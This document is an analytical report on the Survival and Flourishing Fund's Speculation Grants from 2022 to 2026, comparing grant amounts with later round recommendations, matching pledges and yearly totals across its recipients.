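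Thirty-four of the 71 recipients from 2024 received another Speculation Grant in 2025. A grant guarantees entry to only one round, so returning organisations need a new one. The amounts often changed sharply. The AI Policy Institute's grant rose from $10,000 to $200,000, while the Effective Institutions Project's fell from $210,000 to $20,000.

SFF's headline figures for 2025 divide the Speculation Grants into four parts:

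| Status when SFF announced the results | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid, within the recommendations | $6.15 million |
| Awarded but not yet paid | $0.05 million |
| Awarded as matching pledges | $0.88 million |
| Already paid, in excess of the recommendations | $0.59 million |
| Total | $7.67 million |

The total agrees with the round table, but it counts awards, and SFF had paid only $6.74 million of them by then. Recipients would get the $0.88 million in matching pledges only if they raised money from other donors. The table doesn't show which Speculation Grants had this condition.

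### The 2026 round

The 2026 main round was by far the largest yet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, over twice the upper end of its $14–28 million estimate. Its home page lists 115 recommendations for the round but, as usual, doesn't mark Speculation Grants, so readers can't use it to calculate the year's Speculation Grant total.

The listed recommendations add up to about $63.1 million:

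| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $29.0 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, direct grants | $25.1 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.0 million |

This is about $0.5 million less than SFF's headline figure. In 2024 and 2025 the headline included Speculation Grants in excess of the recommendations, which probably explains the gap. The full total must be much higher. If Speculation Grants were as common and as large on average among the 115 entries as in 2025, they would come to about $10 million.

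In 2026, SFF added three "theme rounds", on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applicants to these also need a Speculation Grant, and Speculators can move an application from the main round to a theme round that suits it better. SFF planned to distribute $2–4 million in each theme round and announce the results by the end of November. Any Speculation Grants for these rounds would add to the 2026 total.

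### Yearly totals

The published Speculation Grants from 2022 to 2025 total about $20.8 million, counted by the year of the round, not the year of payment.

The totals are best read as minimums because the round tables leave out most recipients without a recommendation and cover only the main rounds. In 2024, for example, SFF ran a separate $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on the use of AI chips, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. However, the two possible duplicates in 2022 and 2023 may make the totals for those years too high.

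The figures can also change after publication, so older copies of the tables may give different amounts. SFF says the 2024 and 2025 tables contain "most" of the recommendations, and that it may add others or drop some that prove too difficult to carry out.

| Year of round | Entries | Speculation Grants | Median | Largest | Main rounds' total | Speculation Grants as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
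| 2022 | 30 | $2,372,325 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $18 million | 13% |
| 2023 | 23 | $5,872,645 | $175,000 | $885,000 | $42 million | 14% |
| 2024 | 71 | $4,833,976 | $20,000 | $1,120,000 | $20 million | 24% |
| 2025 | 82 | $7,672,101 | $40,000 | $520,000 | $35 million | 22% |
| 2026 | Not on the home page list | Not on the home page list | – | – | $64 million | – |
| Total, 2022–2025 | 206 | $20,751,047 | | | $115 million | 18% |

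## Which recipients went on to larger grants

SFF's round tables from the second half of 2022 to 2025 show a recommendation larger than the Speculation Grant in 153 of 182 cases (84%), an equal one in 6 and a smaller one in 23. The true share with a larger recommendation is probably lower, because the tables leave out most recipients for which a round recommended nothing. The standalone list doesn't exclude those recipients, and 8 of its 20 recipients (40%) later received a recommendation larger than their early Speculation Grants.

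| Round | Speculation Grants | Recommendation larger | Same | Recommendation smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| First half of 2023 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second half of 2023 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 2024 | 71 | 64 | 0 | 7 |
| 2025 | 82 | 72 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 182 | 153 | 6 | 23 |

The differences were often large. The median recommendation was about six times the Speculation Grant in 2024 and about four times in 2025.

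Some recipients get more than their Speculation Grant only if they raise money elsewhere. In 12 of the 72 cases in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table, everything beyond the Speculation Grant was a matching pledge, and these pledges total $6.1 million. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a match of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it would have to raise about $2.8 million to claim its full pledge of $696,000. SFF also boosted the evaluations of applicants who accepted pledges, which raised some of the 2025 recommendations.

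Some of the exact matches may not be coincidences. The Millennium Project had a Speculation Grant of $15,950 and a recommendation for the same amount, while every other recommendation in the table is in whole thousands. SFF or Tallinn may have set the total to match the grant. If so, the recommendations aren't fully independent of the Speculators' choices.

### The exception in late 2023

The second half of 2023 is the only round in the table where most Speculation Grants exceeded the recommendation, partly because of how SFF combined its results with those of Lightspeed Grants.

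Lightspeed, for example, recommended $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with no first instalment, and SFF's round recommended $397,875. SFF explains that its round chose a total for each applicant after Lightspeed had decided, so the $397,875 was the rest of a $420,000 target. A paragraph mark (¶) in the Action Fund's row means that the Speculation Grant replaced both SFF's recommendation and Lightspeed's second instalment. The Action Fund was therefore due its full Speculation Grant of $600,000, which was $180,000 more than the two programmes had recommended.

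The number of excess cases depends on which recommendations count:

| Recommendations counted | Speculation Grants that were larger |
|---|---|
| SFF's round, Tallinn's money only | 7 of 12 |
| SFF's round, including the Future of Life Institute's money | 5 of 12 |
| SFF's round and Lightspeed | 4 of 12 |

The remaining four are the Action Fund, SERI MATS, Topos Institute and Wytham Abbey. Of these, SERI MATS had by far the largest excess, about $539,000.

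Apollo Research's full recommendation was $605,331, more than its Speculation Grant of $490,000. The recommendation is split across two columns, with $490,000 in one and $115,331 through SFF's sister company in the other.

### Recipients missing from the tables

Every organisation in the 2024 and 2025 tables has a recommendation above zero. If a Speculator funded a group and the Recommenders then gave it nothing, the group wouldn't normally appear. Orthogonal and Wytham Abbey are exceptions from 2023, included because Lightspeed recommended funding for them even though SFF's round didn't.

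The 2025 table shows a larger recommendation for 88% of Speculation Grants. If the table leaves out 20 recipients that got nothing from the round, the true share would be 71%.

The rows in the tables account for all of the excess in SFF's headline figures, $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025. Either every recipient of a Speculation Grant got a recommendation, or SFF left those without one out of its sums too, so we can't tell from these figures how many recipients are missing from the tables.

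The second explanation seems more likely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the software would have distributed an extra $5 million or $15 million. It includes four organizations that aren't in the 2025 table: the Association for Computing Machinery, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Manifold for Charity and Non-Trivial Ventures. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluates have a Speculation Grant, so most of these four probably had one.

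However, the list doesn't identify Speculation Grants. It also includes an applicant only if the extra money would be at least $100,000 or 10% of its request, so it misses the applicants that the Recommenders liked least. The number of Speculation Grants approved before each round would make up for these omissions, but SFF doesn't publish it.

### The 20 early recipients

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's standalone list gives a fairer test because it includes grants whatever happened next. Eight of its 20 recipients appear in later results with a recommendation larger than their early Speculation Grants:

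| Recipient | Early Speculation Grants | First larger recommendation | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Safety Fund | $340,000 | $582,000 | First half of 2022 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $190,000 | $378,000 | 2025 |
| PARPA | $110,000 | $200,000 | Second half of 2022 |
| Convergent Research | $100,000 | $389,000 | First half of 2022 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's research group | $100,000 | $274,000 | First half of 2023 |
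| Foresight Institute | $80,000 | $175,000 | 2025 |
| 1Day Sooner | $75,000 | $500,000 | First half of 2022 |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | $397,000 | First half of 2022 |

These eight received 61% of the money on the standalone list. Only Topos had a recommendation of its own before 2022, though the Foresight Institute had been the receiving charity for another project in 2021. Speculators may therefore have introduced SFF to several of the others.

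For four more recipients, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page lists only the Speculation Grant amounts: AddisCoder, the Cave Exploration Society, the Maine School of Science and Mathematics and the MISE Foundation. At least two of them had Speculation Grants larger than their recommended grants. The fund's table for the first half of 2022 shows recommendations of $5,000 each for AddisCoder, which had a $30,000 Speculation Grant, and the Cave Exploration Society, which had a $20,000 one.

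The other eight don't appear in any round from 2019 to 2026, either under their own names or under those of the charities that received their grants. They are Silent Cry, Second Foundation, The Modern Agriculture Foundation and five of the mathematics and science education groups. Some may never have applied again.

Both AI safety recipients and all four in science and technology later received a larger recommendation, as did the Effective Institutions Project and 1Day Sooner. None of the eight education groups did. The Recommenders may have thought the education grants were good charity but a poor fit for a fund concerned with humanity's survival.

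The 40% rate may not apply to later grants. The standalone list is from the programme's first months, when Speculators funded a wider range of causes. But these recipients had up to four years to get a larger recommendation, while the round tables compare each grant only with the next result.

### Large grants and small ones

Large Speculation Grants exceed the recommendation much more often than small ones. The table combines 2024 and 2025:

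| Size of Speculation Grant | Grants | Larger than the recommendation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Over $20,000 but under $100,000 | 56 | 4 | 7% |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| $200,000 or more | 21 | 8 | 38% |

In 2025 alone, the figures were 5 of 15 for grants of at least $200,000 and 2 of 67 for smaller ones.

Much of this follows from the size of the grants. A round almost never recommends less than $10,000 for a listed organisation, so a $10,000 grant rarely exceeds the recommendation. A $400,000 grant is much more likely to exceed it.

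Organisations that received more from Speculators, however, also tended to get larger recommendations, perhaps because they needed more money. In 2025, recipients of at least $200,000 from Speculators had a median recommendation of $516,000, compared with $195,000 for the rest. The medians for 2024 were about $329,000 and $134,000, though only six recipients had received at least $200,000.

### Four contrasting cases

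PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, had the largest relative increase in 2025. It received a $20,000 Speculation Grant and then a recommendation of $1,014,000. Almost all of the recommendation came from the three Recommenders in the Freedom Track, while the six in the Main Track contributed $12,000. The $994,000 beyond the Speculation Grant was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS could claim in full only if it raised the same amount elsewhere by June 30, 2026. The Speculation Grant is weak evidence of how much its Speculator thought PIBBSS deserved, because $20,000 was enough to get it into the round.

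The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had the opposite result in 2024. Speculators gave it $480,000 and the round recommended $32,000. The $448,000 difference was more than half of that year's excess. The grant probably cost the Speculators' budgets a lot too. If SFF valued only the $32,000 when it settled the grant, the budgets would have got back at most $96,000, even with the normalising factor of 3 in SFF's example.

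The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received more from Speculators than the funding rounds recommended in both 2024 ($260,000 against $53,000) and 2025 ($235,000 against $85,000). The whole recommendation came from the Freedom Track in 2024 and from the Main Track in 2025. Speculators, who may not have been the same people in both years, kept funding the institute generously after the 2024 recommendation had come in much lower than their grants.

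The Effective Institutions Project shows how much the answer can depend on the year:

| Year | Speculation Grants | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $190,000 | None listed |
| 2023 | None listed | None listed |
| 2024 | $210,000 | $145,000 |
| 2025 | $20,000 | $378,000 |
| 2026 | Not marked | $2,192,000 |

In 2024 Speculators seemed to have given the project too much. Two years later it received one of the larger recommendations in the round, including $1,723,000 from Moskovitz. The 2025 increase was partly conditional, since $358,000 was a matching pledge of 25 cents per dollar raised. The project would have had to raise $1,432,000 by the end of March 2026 to claim the full match.

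### How the home page can mislead

When a Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, SFF's home page sometimes lists the grant and sometimes the recommendation. It lists the grant for at least three cases from the first half of 2022, the recommendation for the 2023 cases, the grant for all seven 2024 cases, and the recommendation for all seven 2025 cases.

The Australian lab is therefore listed with $480,000, which wrongly suggests that the round endorsed that amount. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's amount appears to fall from $260,000 in 2024 to $85,000 in 2025, although its recommendation rose by $32,000. The round tables are better for comparing years.

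The home page still helps identify Speculation Grants made as matching pledges in 2025, which the round table doesn't mark. It lists MIRI's entire $1,607,000 as a pledge, while the round table lists a pledge of $1,392,000. The difference is MIRI's $215,000 Speculation Grant. The same comparison suggests that Lightcone's $150,000 and $195,000 of Palisade Research's $205,000 were also pledges. These three account for $560,000 of the $880,000 in Speculation Grants that SFF awarded as matching pledges.

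### Mistake or difference of judgment?

An excess could mean that a Speculator made a mistake, or that the Speculator and the Recommenders reasonably disagreed. The 14 cases in 2024 and 2025 probably include some of each.

In nine of the 14 cases, the recommendation was still at least 64% of the Speculation Grant. James Payor, an independent researcher, received $210,000 and had a recommendation of $202,000. A gap this small means only that the Recommenders saw better uses for the last few thousand dollars, and is little evidence against the grant as a whole.

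The other five recommendations were less than half of the Speculation Grant and are harder to explain away. The S-process favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so a low recommendation suggests that none of the 12 Recommenders was keen to give much more. The recommendation for the Australian lab was only a fifteenth of its Speculation Grant.

Still, no Recommender publicly disendorsed any of the 14. Recommenders did disendorse three projects in those years (the Charter Cities Institute, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology), and all three had recommendations larger than their Speculation Grants. A project can therefore look like a success in the tables even when evaluators strongly disagreed about it.

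Later rounds also sometimes came round to the Speculators' view. Twelve organisations account for the 14 cases, and six of them later had a recommendation larger than the Speculation Grant that had once seemed too big:

| Recipient | Speculation Grant in excess | Recommendation that year | Later recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Strategy Roleplay | $49,256 (2024) | $9,000 | $523,000 (2026) |
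| AI Safety Info | $60,000 (2024) | $47,000 | $188,000 (2026, two entries) |
| Effective Institutions Project | $210,000 (2024) | $145,000 | $378,000 (2025) |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 (2025) | $30,000 | $673,000 (2026) |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 (2025) | $289,000 | $492,000 (2026) |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 (2025) | $220,000 | $753,000 (2026, as Less Death Inc.) |

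This is weaker support for the Speculators than it looks, because the 2026 round distributed nearly twice as much money as the one before. It also had a second major donor, Moskovitz, who accounted for all but $13,000 of the recommendation for Less Death. The organisations may also have improved or asked for more money.

Technology Strategy Roleplay is the best evidence that a Speculator spotted a promising organisation early. Its recommendation rose from $9,000 to $523,000 in two years, and all of the later sum came from Tallinn, who was also the donor in 2024. But a larger recommendation is still a forecast of how much good the money will do, and neither the recommendations nor the Speculation Grants measure what the organisations achieved with it.
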